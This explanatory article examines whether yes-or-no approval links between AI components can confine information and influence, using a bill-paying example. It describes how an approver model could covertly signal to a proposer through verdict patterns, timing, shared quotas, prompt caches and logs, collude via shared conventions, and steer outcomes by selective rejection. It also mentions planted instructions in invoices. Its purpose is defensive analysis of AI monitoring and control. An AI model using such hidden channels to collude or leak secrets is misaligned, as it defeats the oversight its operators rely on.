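# Can approval-only links between AI components confine information and influence?

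## What an approval-only link is and what it is supposed to confine

An approval-only link is a connection between two components of a computer system that lets one component answer the other only with a verdict from a small fixed set, usually approve or reject. Suppose a company uses two language models to pay its bills. One model, the proposer, reads incoming invoices and drafts payments, each with a payee, an amount and a line of reference text. The other, the approver, holds confidential data on the company's balances, payroll and terms with other suppliers. The approver reads each draft and approves or rejects it, without giving a reason or asking questions. If it approves the draft, the bank sends the money.

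The company has reason to distrust both models. Strangers write the invoices and may have planted instructions in them for the proposer. The approver knows things that a proposer exposed to such instructions should not learn. A yes or a no seems too small to carry a secret or an argument, so the narrow link seems to protect against leaks and persuasion.

Banks in Europe already give answers of this kind. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2, a card issuer may ask a customer's bank whether the account holds enough for a given payment. The bank must answer yes or no and may not state the balance. The customer must have consented beforehand and must have started a payment for that exact amount. The card issuer may not store the answer or use it for anything else. Presumably the drafters thought that even a yes or no could do harm. The EU's banking authority,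 the EBA, describes the same format for services that start payments on a customer's behalf, which is closer still to the company's proposer. The rule remains in force. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the EU Council adopted its position on the replacement texts on 29 October 2026, but by PwC Legal's account those texts apply only 21 months after they enter into force.

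### Three flows through one link

Engineers may call an approval-only link a one-bit link because the verdict is a single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The name doesn't describe any other part of the arrangement.

The proposer sends the approver a proposal, which usually carries a lot of information. If the payment's reference line holds 140 characters from an alphabet of 64, it can take 64^140 = 2^840 different values, so that line alone can carry 840 bits. The approver sends back a one-bit verdict. If the verdict is yes, the payment goes to the bank and the payee with everything the proposer wrote in it, including all 840 bits of the reference line.

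Restricting each verdict to one bit therefore limits how fast the proposer can learn about the account from the approver's answers. It doesn't limit what the proposer can tell the approver, or what leaves the company afterwards. For example, a proposer that had worked out the size of the payroll from a few dozen verdicts could disguise the figure as an invoice number in its next payment to an accomplice.

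A proposal can carry much more information if the proposer composes it freely than if it chooses from a fixed menu. With free-form proposals, the 840 bits are available. If the proposer must choose from 50 known payees and 10 standard amounts, with no reference line, it can make only 500 different drafts, and choosing one conveys about 9 bits.

*Containment Verification* (2026) describes a formal approach similar to the menu. An AI agent's outputs reach the outside world only as values of a declared type, and a proof covers every value that the type allows, so the guarantee holds however the model was trained. The proof establishes that only actions within the policy get through, but it does not keep the menu short. A type with a free-text field would let the 840 bits through again.

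The approver may also have to judge items that a third party wrote, such as a supplier's invoice. The proposer then controls little beyond which invoices to forward and when, while the supplier's words go directly to the approver. Screening tools for AI agents work in roughly this way. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a classifier in Google's browser that checks every page the browser's AI agent sees for planted instructions and blocks actions that stem from a page it has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar probe that screens the files and web pages the company's coding agent reads. That probe's verdict is only advisory, because it passes flagged text along with a warning attached.

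### What designers hope for

Designers hope that the narrow answer will keep the approver from manipulating the proposer, since a bare yes contains no argument. They also hope to stop hidden signalling, in which the two models pass account data or coordinate without the company's knowledge. Finally, they hope that if one model has picked up a goal its makers did not intend, the other will not acquire it through the link.

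In slides on containing an artificial general intelligence, Babcock argues that if people ask the system only a small number of multiple-choice questions, "there's no room to hide messages or tricks". *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) develops this idea for an Oracle, an AI that sits in a box and only answers questions. In the most extreme design, the Oracle may answer only yes or no. In a looser one, it chooses from a list of answers, none of which could lead to its escape. Designers could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones, though this protection depends on the estimate being accurate.

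Computer security distinguishes confidentiality, which means keeping secrets in, from integrity, which means keeping untrusted influence out. Manipulation and the spread of goals are failures of integrity. Hidden signalling is mostly a failure of confidentiality, as when the approver's pattern of yes and no encodes payroll data. It can also be a failure of integrity. For example, if the two models share a convention that a refused payment on a Friday means "begin", the approver can give the proposer an order without revealing any secret.

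Limiting the verdict to one bit protects integrity only in the direction from approver to proposer. The proposal has no such limit, so it can include an invoice with text that persuades the approver to say yes. A single yes has almost no effect on the proposer's goals, but the concern becomes serious when developers train the proposer on many thousands of verdicts, as they do when they use model judges to grade another model's outputs.

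### Lampson's confinement problem

The underlying problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure the program does not pass the data on. He called the program the service and its supplier the owner.

Lampson wrote that even without any unauthorized access, the service can harm the customer in two ways. It may fail to perform as advertised, or it may leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Bad output leaves evidence the customer can use to claim compensation, while a leak generally leaves no sign. The two harms roughly correspond to failures of integrity and confidentiality, though Lampson did not classify them that way, and his confinement problem concerns only the leak.

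He divided the possible leaks by the kind of channel they use:

- Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outside program can read. A file is the obvious case. A file lock is a subtler one: if the system refuses to open a file that another program has open, the service can hold the file open to send a one and close it to send a zero, and the owner reads the bit by trying to open the file.
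- Legitimate channels exist to carry information to the owner anyway. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner must get a copy, so the service can encode data in it. Restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and getting to zero takes more drastic measures.
- Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, are effects that nobody intended for communication at all. The service varies how hard it works the machine, and a program of the owner's notices the slowdown. Noise does not close such a channel, because a suitable code gets the data through so long as the effect is not zero.

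The meaning of "covert" has since widened. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists now call storage and timing channels covert and treat the misuse of legitimate channels as information hiding. In a broad modern sense, a covert channel is any path that carries information against the security policy, usually one that nobody intended for communication.

Forbidding the service to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson thought that rule impractical. His remedy for legitimate and covert channels is masking, which means that the customer determines what goes into them. The operating system then enforces the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the service down or adding spurious disk traffic. The customer therefore decides even what the bill says. Lampson conceded that this looks absurd at first sight, but he answered that the vendor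 can publish specifications from which the customer computes the price, and that the service has the right to reject the call. He compared the scheme to industrial purchase orders.

This is an early form of the approval-only idea. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells it with the customer generating the bill and the owner accepting or rejecting it. In Lampson's text, the service rejects the call instead. If the service can refuse after reading the customer's data, its refusal can leak one bit to an owner who learns of it, which Lampson does not discuss. In the later version, the owner has seen only a bill that the customer computed, so it has no such data to leak.

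Schroeder de Witt, who argues that strategic senders can do great harm with very few bits, also makes Lampson sound more pessimistic than he was. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, but he argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible. Schroeder de Witt presents limiting a channel's capacity as a fallback for when the channel can't be removed, whereas Lampson offered it as a less demanding alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage.

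Neither version applies directly to the company's payments. The bill is safe because the party with the secret determines its contents, and in the later version the party without the secret only answers. In the payments example the approver has the secret, so its answers can leak information. Masking here would mean that the company fixes the verdict by a rule, such as approving whenever the balance covers the amount, so that the approver has no choice it could use to signal. Each answer would still reveal whether the balance covers the amount.

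### Bits, entropy and capacity

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a way to measure the size of a leak. A fair coin toss has two equally likely results, and learning the result gives one bit. Entropy extends this measure to unequal odds. It is the average information in one result, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of result x. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bit, because an observer can usually predict the result.

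Suppose a clerk watches a fair coin and reports each toss, but gets one report in ten wrong, at random. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much the reports reveal about the tosses. It is the uncertainty about the toss minus the uncertainty that remains after hearing the report, which here is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bit per toss. If the clerk guessed blindly, the mutual information would be zero, even though each report would still have an entropy of one bit. Likewise, an approver that decided by tossing its own coin would produce high-entropy verdicts that revealed nothing about the company's accounts.

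Capacity is the highest mutual information per use that a sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each symbol. For the error-prone clerk it is again about 0.53 bit. Shannon proved that long enough codes can approach this rate with as few errors as the sender likes, so a thousand reports can reliably deliver roughly 530 bits. Lampson's remark about noise rests on this result. An error-free yes-or-no answer has a capacity of one bit per use, and multiplying capacity by the number of uses per second gives a rate in bits per second. For an approver that nobody fully trusts, capacity is the figure to use rather than entropy, because entropy describes only the verdicts the approver happens to give, while capacity is the most it could send if it set out to signal.

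### Where such links appear now

Many programmers now work with an approver every day. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate reviewing agent for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the area where it can act freely. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. At that rate, an honest verdict carries about as much information as a toss of a coin weighted 99 to 1, although a yes-or-no answer can still carry a full bit.

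Anthropic's coding agent has a comparable classifier, whose first stage produces a single yes or no. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans use it by default from 14 August 2026, unless the user has chosen otherwise (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Parker describes a critic model in Chrome that sees only metadata about each action the agent plans, and whose only job is to approve or reject it.

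Approval-only links also suit the quarantined language models in the dual-LLM pattern, which separates trusted from untrusted data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) count this pattern among the most principled defences against planted instructions in *The LLMbda Calculus*. With such a link, a quarantined model that reads a stranger's invoice could answer only yes or no.

All three commercial approvers return more than one bit. When Chrome's critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, and Anthropic's classifier returns its reason with each denial. Trębacz and colleagues write that their Codex reviewer also returns more than a refusal. This has a practical purpose, since Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of denials. But it makes the return path much wider. At six bits per character, a 100-character reason can carry 600 bits. Even without reasons,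 the Codex link could carry more than one bit per request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex learns of a timeout separately from a denial, so there are three possible answers and the ceiling is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

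## Listing every channel between the two components

Before measuring anything, anyone judging an approval-only link has to find the possible answers besides approval and refusal, such as the timeout that Codex can see. They can find these by listing everything that one component can change and the other can observe.

Gligor (1993) wrote *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* for the US government's National Computer Security Center, to help the companies that built operating systems for classified data and the officials who evaluated those systems. The guide describes a covert channel in terms of a system variable, the operations a sender can use to alter it, and the operations a receiver can use to view it. The variable need not look like data, and can be Lampson's file lock, a counter or a queue.

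Gligor separates storage channels, such as the file lock, from timing channels, in which the sender varies its use of a resource such as the processor and the receiver notices the change in its own response time. In practice, a receiver can check a storage channel later, because a full disk stays full, but it has to time a delay as it happens.

Gligor concedes that theory offers no fundamental distinction between storage and timing channels, and one of his examples shows why. A disk arm sweeps up and down, serving requests in the order it reaches them. The receiver first requests cylinder 55. The sender then requests 53 or 57, which sets the arm moving down or up. The receiver requests both 52 and 58, and whichever finishes first reveals the sender's choice. Gligor classifies this as a timing channel, but the receiver needs no clock. An approver holding two drafts can send a bit the same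 way, by choosing which one to answer first.

### The shared resource matrix

In 1983 Kemmerer proposed a systematic way to list the channels, using a shared resource matrix. Each row is an attribute of a resource both sides share, and each column is an operation that one of them can perform. Gligor swaps the rows and columns. For each operation, the analyst writes R beside the attributes it reads and M beside those it modifies. An attribute that one side can modify and the other can read is a candidate channel.

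Next, the analyst looks for indirect reading. If the approver reads the payroll and changes a counter according to what it found, a proposer that reads the counter is in effect reading the payroll. The analyst adds an R for every such case and repeats the step until no new cases appear (taking the transitive closure).

Suppose the company's two models draw on one quota of model calls, and the approver makes an extra call each time it looks something up. A fragment of the matrix would look like this, with the entries that the closure adds in brackets:

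| Attribute | Approver judges a draft | Proposer submits a draft and gets the answer | Proposer makes some other model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll data | R | (R) | (R) |
| Verdict | M | R | |
| Calls left in the quota | M | | R, M |

At first only the approver reads the payroll. After the closure the proposer reads it too, through two channels, the verdict and the quota. The designers knew about the verdict but may well have overlooked the quota.

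The analyst then labels each candidate. Gligor lists four labels: L if a legal channel already connects the two parties, N if nobody could learn anything useful, S if the sender and receiver are the same process, and P for a potential covert channel. In an operating system, the analyst can ignore candidates labeled L, because two programs that may exchange messages freely gain nothing from a covert channel. But the company's policy allows the approver only one bit per draft, so the quota row is a P even though a legal channel runs between the same two components.

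The analyst also has to read the matrix in the other direction, for integrity. In Gligor's example, someone with a low integrity rating sends hidden input to an accounts payable program through a covert channel, and the program prints cheques that it should not. In the company's case, limiting the proposer to a menu of 500 drafts would achieve little if the proposer could also write to a notes file that the approver reads.

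### Working through the payments link

The table below lists the main attributes through which the company's approver might send something to the proposer. The last column gives the effect of a rule that the approver may answer only "approve" or "reject".

| Attribute | How the approver could change it | How the proposer could notice | Type | Effect of the yes-or-no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Chooses the answer | Reads it | Declared | Narrows it to one bit |
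| Latency | Reasons for longer | Times the answer | Timing | None |
| Order of answers | Answers a later draft first | Sees which answer arrives first | Either | None |
| Errors and timeouts | Causes a fault or misses the deadline | Gets an error instead of a verdict | Storage | None, unless software turns failures into "reject" |
| Abstentions | Declines to decide | Gets "unsure" or no answer | Storage | Closes "unsure"; silence becomes a timeout |
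| Retries | Gives a malformed answer | Sees a delay or a lower quota | Either | None, and may create it |
| Shared quota or token budget | Makes extra calls | Reads the count or hits the limit | Storage | None |
| Shared cache | Sends a prompt with an agreed opening | Sees cached tokens or a faster reply | Either | None |
| Logs | Writes more, or different, entries | Reads the log | Storage | None |
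| Shared memory | Saves a note or file | Opens it | Storage | None |
| Shared accelerator | Keeps the chip busy | Finds its own calls slower | Timing | None |
| Common model weights | Cannot, while running | Has the same weights | Not a channel alone | None |

The approval-only rule helps most with the verdict, because it removes reasons, questions and any choice of wording. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, applies a milder restriction. It bans raw byte streams but lists four channels that remain: the timing of calls, the length of outputs, whether an agent makes a call at all, and the choice among legitimate phrasings. A one-bit verdict closes the length and phrasing channels on the way back to the proposer but leaves the other two open.

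A strict format can also create a channel. If the software discards anything other than "approve" or "reject" and asks again, an approver can deliberately give a malformed answer. The proposer never sees that answer, but it may notice the extra delay or the extra call. Treating every malformed answer as "reject" avoids the second call, but it also blocks some good payments when the approver makes a formatting mistake.

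When the two components share model weights, neither changes them while the system runs, so the weights' row contains no M and the matrix shows no channel. But a sender and receiver need a shared code as well as a channel, and two copies of one model might arrive at the same code without exchanging it. The matrix would miss this because it only identifies places where a message could be written.

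### Full tables and running counts

Gligor describes two basic types of storage channel in Secure Xenix, a hardened Unix system. One is the resource-exhaustion channel, in which the sender either uses up a resource that both sides need or leaves some of it free. For example, the system keeps a single table of open files. The sender can fill the table to send a one, and the receiver checks for it by trying to open a file and seeing whether the attempt fails.

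In an event-count channel, the sender signals by changing a count, without exhausting any resource. For example, most systems of the time gave new processes consecutive numbers, so the receiver could start one process, wait, start another, and compare their numbers. A gap meant that the sender had started a process in between, which might stand for a 1 bit.

A shared quota for calling a language model can provide both types of channel. OpenAI sets rate limits per organization and project, not per user, and some groups of models share a limit, so putting the proposer and approver on different models may not give them separate quotas. If the approver uses up a shared quota, the proposer's next call returns a 429 error, which can carry information in the same way as the full file table.

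Some responses include a header that gives the number of requests remaining, which can be used in the same way as the process numbers. Suppose the proposer reads 59 and makes another call. After allowing for the rate at which the quota refills, it expects to read 58. If it reads 57, something else has made a call. Calls from other programs on the same quota would add noise.

A shared prompt cache can serve as either a storage or a timing channel. The server keeps its intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts with the same words. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that common serving software looks up these results by text alone, regardless of who sent it. The approver could therefore signal to the proposer by choosing whether to send a prompt with an agreed opening. The proposer could send the same opening a moment later to see whether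 the server already had it.

The proposer may not need a clock for this. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that API responses report how many tokens, or pieces of text, came from the cache. Organizations never share a cache on that API, but that rule alone doesn't separate two models that belong to the same company.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used response times to detect caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared the cache among all users. The timing test did not detect caching in DeepSeek's API, but the API's responses stated the number of cached tokens, so an analyst who checked only for delays would have missed that channel.

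### Potential and real channels

A row in the matrix is only a potential channel until someone can describe how the two sides would use it. Gligor's guide gives the example of "fork", the Unix operation that copies a running process. It alters the file table by raising the count of processes using each open file, but it doesn't add an entry, so a sender can't use it to fill the table. A method that records only that fork alters the file table would flag it anyway.

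A channel is real only if the sender can control when it makes a suitable change and the receiver can detect that change. The conditions that allow information to flow must also be able to occur while the system runs. The two sides must stay synchronized so that the receiver checks at the right time. An approval-only link makes synchronization easy because the proposer is allowed to send messages to the approver, and each new draft can mark the start of a turn.

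Whether the approver can signal through the quota depends on how requests are counted. OpenAI counts each request against the token limit as the larger of the maximum output length set by the caller and an estimate based on the request's length. An approver that makes exactly one call per draft, with a fixed maximum, therefore can't signal by reasoning for longer. It would need permission to make extra calls or change the maximum. Even an honest approver might leak a little, because if the software pastes account records into the request, the count may reveal how long the records are.

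The cache matches prompts only from the very start, so the approver has to be able to send an opening that the proposer can reproduce. If the software puts the payroll at the top of every prompt the approver handles, the proposer would have to guess the payroll first. Guessing is sometimes feasible, and it doesn't require a sender's cooperation. *Mirage* (2026) describes attackers who take an opening they know, add one candidate continuation at a time, and watch for a faster first token.

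*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that whether the delay is large enough to detect depends on the length of the shared opening, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware. It criticised earlier work for treating all such leaks as equally exploitable. A channel that is harmless on today's hardware may become exploitable after an upgrade, which is a reason to keep channels marked "potential" on the list.

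### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) preferred to start by stating what must not affect what, and then check whether the system complies. They complained that methods based on transitive closure produce many cases that can't occur but that someone still has to analyse.

Their definition treats the system as a machine to which users give commands. A history w is a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees after history w. Write P_G(w) for the history that remains after deleting every command from the users in group G. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if, for every history w and every user u in G′,

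view(u, w) = view(u, P_G(w)).

Under this definition, the members of G′ see exactly what they would have seen if the members of G had done nothing. The definition covers whole histories because a system can store an input and reveal it much later. For example, an approver with memory could read the payroll on Monday and signal it on Friday.

Now let G be the finance staff, who enter the confidential data, and let G′ contain only the proposer. The account starts empty. Finance records a deposit of €10,000, the proposer submits a draft for €6,000, and the approver approves it. If we delete the deposit from the history, the approver rejects the draft. The proposer receives a different answer, so finance interferes with the proposer.

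Any approver that uses its confidential data, for example to check balances, will fail in the same way. Noninterference would require the approver to give the same verdicts with the data as without it, and the company would then have no reason to supply the data. An approver that only compares drafts with a published list of payees can satisfy noninterference.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a defence against leaks from AI agents in which a separate model call receives the protected records and a proposed output, and returns SAFE only if the output is unrelated to the records. By design, the answer depends on the records. Someone who writes the output and learns the answer could therefore submit a sentence naming an illness and learn from a refusal that the illness probably appears in the records.

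So the policy needs an exception, called declassification. *Agent libOS* (2026), a paper on software for running AI agents, refers to earlier work that classified exceptions by what information may be released, who may release it, where and when. In the company's case, the approver may release one verdict, in the reply field, once per draft. *Agent libOS* ties each release to one exact payload and recipient but does not establish noninterference.

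With the exception in place, the company can require something weaker than noninterference. If any two sets of confidential data lead to the same verdicts on a fixed sequence of drafts, everything else the proposer can observe, including delays, errors and quota counts, should also be the same, or equally likely if the system is partly random. Engineers can test this by swapping one set of data for the other. The requirement doesn't limit what the approver encodes in the verdicts, or prevent the proposer from working out a balance by combining many permitted answers. Goguen and Meseguer also left this kind of inference outside their approach.

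### How complete the list can be

Lampson listed six leaks to cover the full range he could think of, but doubted that anyone could make such a list rigorously complete. Later experience mostly supports his doubt. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, wrote that it is generally infeasible even to identify all the covert channels in a system that handles several levels of secrecy.

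The list of channels depends heavily on what the analyst reads. Gligor compared two matrices for three variables in Secure Xenix, one built from the reference manuals and the other from an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. A company that rents its models from a provider is similarly limited to documentation, because it can read about quotas and caches but can't inspect the scheduler.

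Examining source code gives a fuller list of channels and shows where to put delays and audit records, but applying one such method to Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. Automated tools that examined formal specifications were quicker but produced many false alarms. In an analysis of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, one tool flagged 68 flows, of which 14 caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms.

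Goguen and Meseguer's approach can prove that there are no channels, rather than just list possible ones. Analysts used it to find covert channels in LOCK, a secure operating-system kernel. Gligor thought it better suited to showing that a trusted process is isolated than to examining kernels with many shared variables.

These tools were also poor at finding timing channels, because the specifications they analyzed didn't describe timing. Gligor judged the matrix no more effective for this than an ad hoc look at each system call. This is a serious gap for an approval-only link, because the yes-or-no rule doesn't restrict latency.

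Researchers have since applied formal methods to programs that call language models. Garby and colleagues prove a noninterference theorem for every agent that a programmer can write in their language. They criticise an earlier system, FIDES, because its guarantee covers data flow but not control flow, meaning which branch a program takes. That omission would be serious here, since the main effect of a verdict is to select either the branch that pays or the one that doesn't.

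The theorem concerns the code around the model, and no comparable analysis is available for the model itself. In ordinary source code, an analyst can often show that an apparent leak is harmless. For example, one flagged flow in Secure Xenix turned out to be legal because the program always ran an access check first. In a neural network, almost every output depends numerically on almost every input. A flow tool would report that the payroll affects both the verdict and the length of the reasoning, and the analyst would have no such check to rule out a leak. *Agent libOS* combines labels conservatively, so material drawn from a confidential source stays confidential. From these labels, the company can learn that the verdict may depend on the payroll, which it already knew, but not whether the approver is choosing its verdicts in order to signal.

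Proctor and Neumann traced many covert channels to the way systems allocate resources among users at different levels, so they recommended giving each level its own processors. The company could follow this advice and run the proposer and approver under separate accounts, on separate hardware, with no common logs or storage. That would remove the quota, cache, log, memory and accelerator rows without anyone having to find every variable inside them. The verdict would remain, along with its timing, the order of answers and whatever the proposer sees when an answer fails to arrive.

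## Counting the information in the verdicts themselves

Suppose the company has closed every side channel on its list. The two models share no quota, cache, logs or hardware. A small program returns the verdicts in order and at fixed times, and it reports any failure as "reject". The proposer can then learn about the approver's data only from the sequence of approvals and rejections.

### The ceiling

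One verdict can take two values, two verdicts can form four different sequences, and n verdicts can form 2^n. Write S for the confidential data and Y for the whole sequence of verdicts. What Y reveals about S can't exceed the entropy of Y, which is highest when all 2^n sequences are equally likely:

I(S;Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ 2^n = n.

A sequence of n yes-or-no verdicts carries at most n bits, however much data the approver holds and whatever encoding the two models use. This limit holds even if the proposer bases each draft on earlier verdicts, because n verdicts can still form only 2^n sequences. Schroeder de Witt reaches the same kind of limit by multiplying a channel's capacity by the number of messages. He calls it the only confinement guarantee left to a customer who can't write the bill herself.

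As with Codex, a third answer such as "abstain" or "timeout" raises the ceiling to about 1.58 bits per verdict. Twenty verdicts can then form about 3.5 billion sequences instead of about a million. If the link keeps running after a timeout, every later verdict can also use the third answer. If the first timeout shuts the link permanently, the possible records are the yes-or-no sequences of every length from 0 to n. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 of these, so the timeout adds less than one bit in total.

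### Why the approval rate is not a limit

Most approvers accept far more drafts than they reject. If an approver accepts 95% of drafts, the entropy (average information) of each verdict is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bit. The proposer expects approval, so an approval supplies only about 0.07 bit, while a rejection supplies log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

The 0.29 bit is an average for honest verdicts, not a limit. In *Covert Channel Capacity*, Millen (1987) imagines a Trojan horse (a program with a hidden harmful function) that adjusts how often it sends each symbol to get as much information as possible through the channel. An approver that did the same could send a full bit with each verdict by rejecting half the drafts.

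Even if the company sounded an alarm whenever the approval rate moved away from 95%, the approver could still send 26 bits by choosing which five of 100 drafts to reject, because there are 75,287,520 possible choices. To use all 26 bits, it would have to be free to reject sound drafts and pass bad ones. If a fixed rule decides 90 of the drafts and only ten are close calls left to the approver, its choices can add at most 10 bits.

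### Adding random errors

The company could also deliberately make the verdicts unreliable. If its software reverses one verdict in ten at random, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bit, as with the clerk who misreports coin tosses. But this would cause many errors. If 950 of 1,000 drafts were sound, the software would block about 95 good payments and let about five bad ones through.

A company would probably prefer to turn one approval in ten into a rejection and leave every rejection unchanged, so that no error lets a bad payment through. But this lowers the capacity only to about 0.76 bit per verdict, because the proposer can trust every approval it sees.

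Random errors also have to be unpredictable to the proposer. Millen shows this with a two-state machine in which any user's input flips the state and the receiver sees only the current state. The sender can't convey any information if the receiver can't tell whether the other users made an odd or even number of inputs and both are equally likely, but conveys a full bit each time if the receiver knows which it was. Likewise, the random errors would give no protection if the proposer could read the software's log of reversed verdicts.

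Even without the log, the proposer can resubmit the same draft. If it submits the draft five times and each verdict has an independent one-in-ten chance of reversal, the majority verdict is wrong less than 1% of the time. The software could apply the same reversal decision to identical drafts, but the proposer could then change the amount by a cent each time so that the drafts are no longer identical.

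### Questions that build on earlier answers

A proposer can learn a lot from an honest approver that isn't trying to signal. Suppose the balance is a whole number of euros below 2^20 (1,048,576), the approver accepts any draft the balance covers, and the proposer can withdraw a draft before the bank pays.

If the balance is €700,000, the approver accepts the proposer's first try of €524,288, which is half the range. It then rejects €786,432, accepts €655,360 and rejects €720,896. These four verdicts cut about a million possible balances to 65,536. Each further verdict halves the number left, and after 20 in total the proposer knows the balance to the euro.

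If the proposer couldn't withdraw drafts, it could still try a payment of €524,288, then half that amount, and so on down to €1. The approved payments would add up to the original balance, but they would also empty the account. PSD2's rule that each query must match a payment the customer has started makes this kind of search impractical.

The search works because each amount depends on the previous answers. If the proposer had to fix all 20 amounts before it saw any verdict, it could learn only which of 21 ranges contains the balance, which is about 4.4 bits instead of 20. This requirement would cause the company only some delay, but it would not limit what an approver could signal deliberately.

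How much the verdicts reveal also depends on the type of question. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares such a search with guessing a password. A wrong guess rules out only one candidate, so k guesses can divide the possibilities into only k + 1 groups, while k well-chosen comparisons can divide them into 2^k. After 20 wrong guesses, an attacker facing a million possible passwords still has 999,980 left.

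### Padding oracles

Cryptography provides the classic evidence that one-bit answers add up. Many encryption schemes process data in fixed-size blocks and fill the last block with padding. The receiver decrypts the message and checks the padding's format. Vaudenay (2002), in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, observed that the receiver usually reveals the result by sending an acknowledgment or an error message, and showed that attackers can exploit this efficiently. Such a receiver is called a padding oracle.

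In *Padding Oracle Attacks on CBC-mode Encryption with Secret and Random IVs*, Yau, Paterson and Mitchell counted the answers needed to attack padding methods from international standards. In one example with 64-bit blocks, an attacker could recover 56 of the 64 bits with about 900 "valid" or "invalid" answers on average. In the best case for the attacker, n − 1 answers revealed all but one bit of an n-bit block (63 answers for a 64-bit block).

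In the best case, each answer halves the range of possibilities and so gives one bit, the theoretical maximum. The example is more like guessing a password. It needs about 16 answers per bit because most answers are "invalid", which the attacker already expected, so they reveal little.

The receiver in these attacks is honest and follows a fixed rule. The scheme kept its starting values secret and random, as a draft standard advised, which made the attack harder but did not prevent it. Yau and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used the same kind of answer to extract e-mail passwords from an implementation of SSL, a protocol for protecting internet connections.

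### Choosing one item from many

The company might ask the proposer for several drafts and let the approver pick one. A choice among N drafts conveys up to log₂ N bits, so picking one of 16 conveys up to 4 bits. This is a narrower link than separate verdicts on all 16, which could convey up to 16 bits.

The proposer can learn what the approver prefers from those 4 bits, which also determine which payment goes ahead. Both effects grow with repetition. If the proposer writes a ten-paragraph report and the approver picks one of 16 versions of each paragraph, the approver's choices add up to 40 bits. The approver has then selected one report from about a trillion possible ones, even though the proposer wrote all the text.

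An approver that sees one draft at a time can steer in the same way by rejecting drafts until it gets one it favours. Suppose each draft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one the approver favours. If the proposer will try up to 3,000 times, the approver has about a 95% chance of getting such a draft. With a limit of five tries, the chance is about 0.5%. The approver can't get anything the proposer would never write, but a proposer that writes freely may eventually produce almost anything.

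*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) applies the same count to a quarantined model that sorts a stranger's email into one of n categories. The stranger can influence the category, which carries at most log₂ n bits, but can't insert any text. FIDES relies on similar reasoning for its typed outputs. The program has to fix the list of categories in advance, and Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the bound to future work. When the approver picks among drafts, the proposer writes the list, so log₂ N measures only the information the choice adds, and the drafts themselves may contain far more.

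### The chance of a correct guess

Shannon's measure averages over all the values a secret might take, and the average can hide a serious risk. Smith proposed measuring the chance that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before any verdicts, this chance is V(S) = max P(s), the probability of the likeliest value. After the verdicts, it is on average

V(S|Y) = Σ_y max_s P(s) P(y|s).

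Min-entropy is −log₂ of this chance, and the min-entropy leakage is the amount by which the verdicts reduce it, log₂ [V(S|Y)/V(S)].

One of Smith's examples, restated in terms of verdicts, shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose two approvers each hold a random 64-bit key and return 64 verdicts. Approver A sends its whole key if the last three bits are zero and otherwise approves everything. Approver B always sends only the last nine bits of its key.

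| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | About 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key in one try | About 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^55 |
| Min-entropy leakage | About 61 bits | 9 bits |

A gives away the entire key one time in eight, but the Shannon figures alone make B look slightly more worrying.

The measures also differ when verdicts are randomly reversed. If the secret is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the software reverses one verdict in ten, the Shannon leakage is 0.53 bit. An attacker who trusts the verdict will guess the secret correctly 90% of the time instead of 50%. The min-entropy leakage is therefore log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bit, so the errors protect a single important fact less than the Shannon figure suggests.

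The ceiling of n bits holds under both measures. The sum for V(S|Y) has at most 2^n terms, and none is larger than V(S), so n verdicts can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 2^n. After 20 verdicts, an attacker has at most one chance in 2^44 of guessing a random 64-bit key. But one verdict may be enough to reveal whether a merger will go ahead.

*Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes a long-standing debate over which measure is better. Smith admits weaknesses in his measure, which assigns one bit of leakage to both a password guess and a comparison, even though a series of comparisons reveals far more than a series of guesses. Anyone using it should therefore apply it to the whole series of verdicts rather than add up the figures for single verdicts. Neither measure accounts for how harmful it would be to leak a particular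 bit.

### Blocked runs and retry loops

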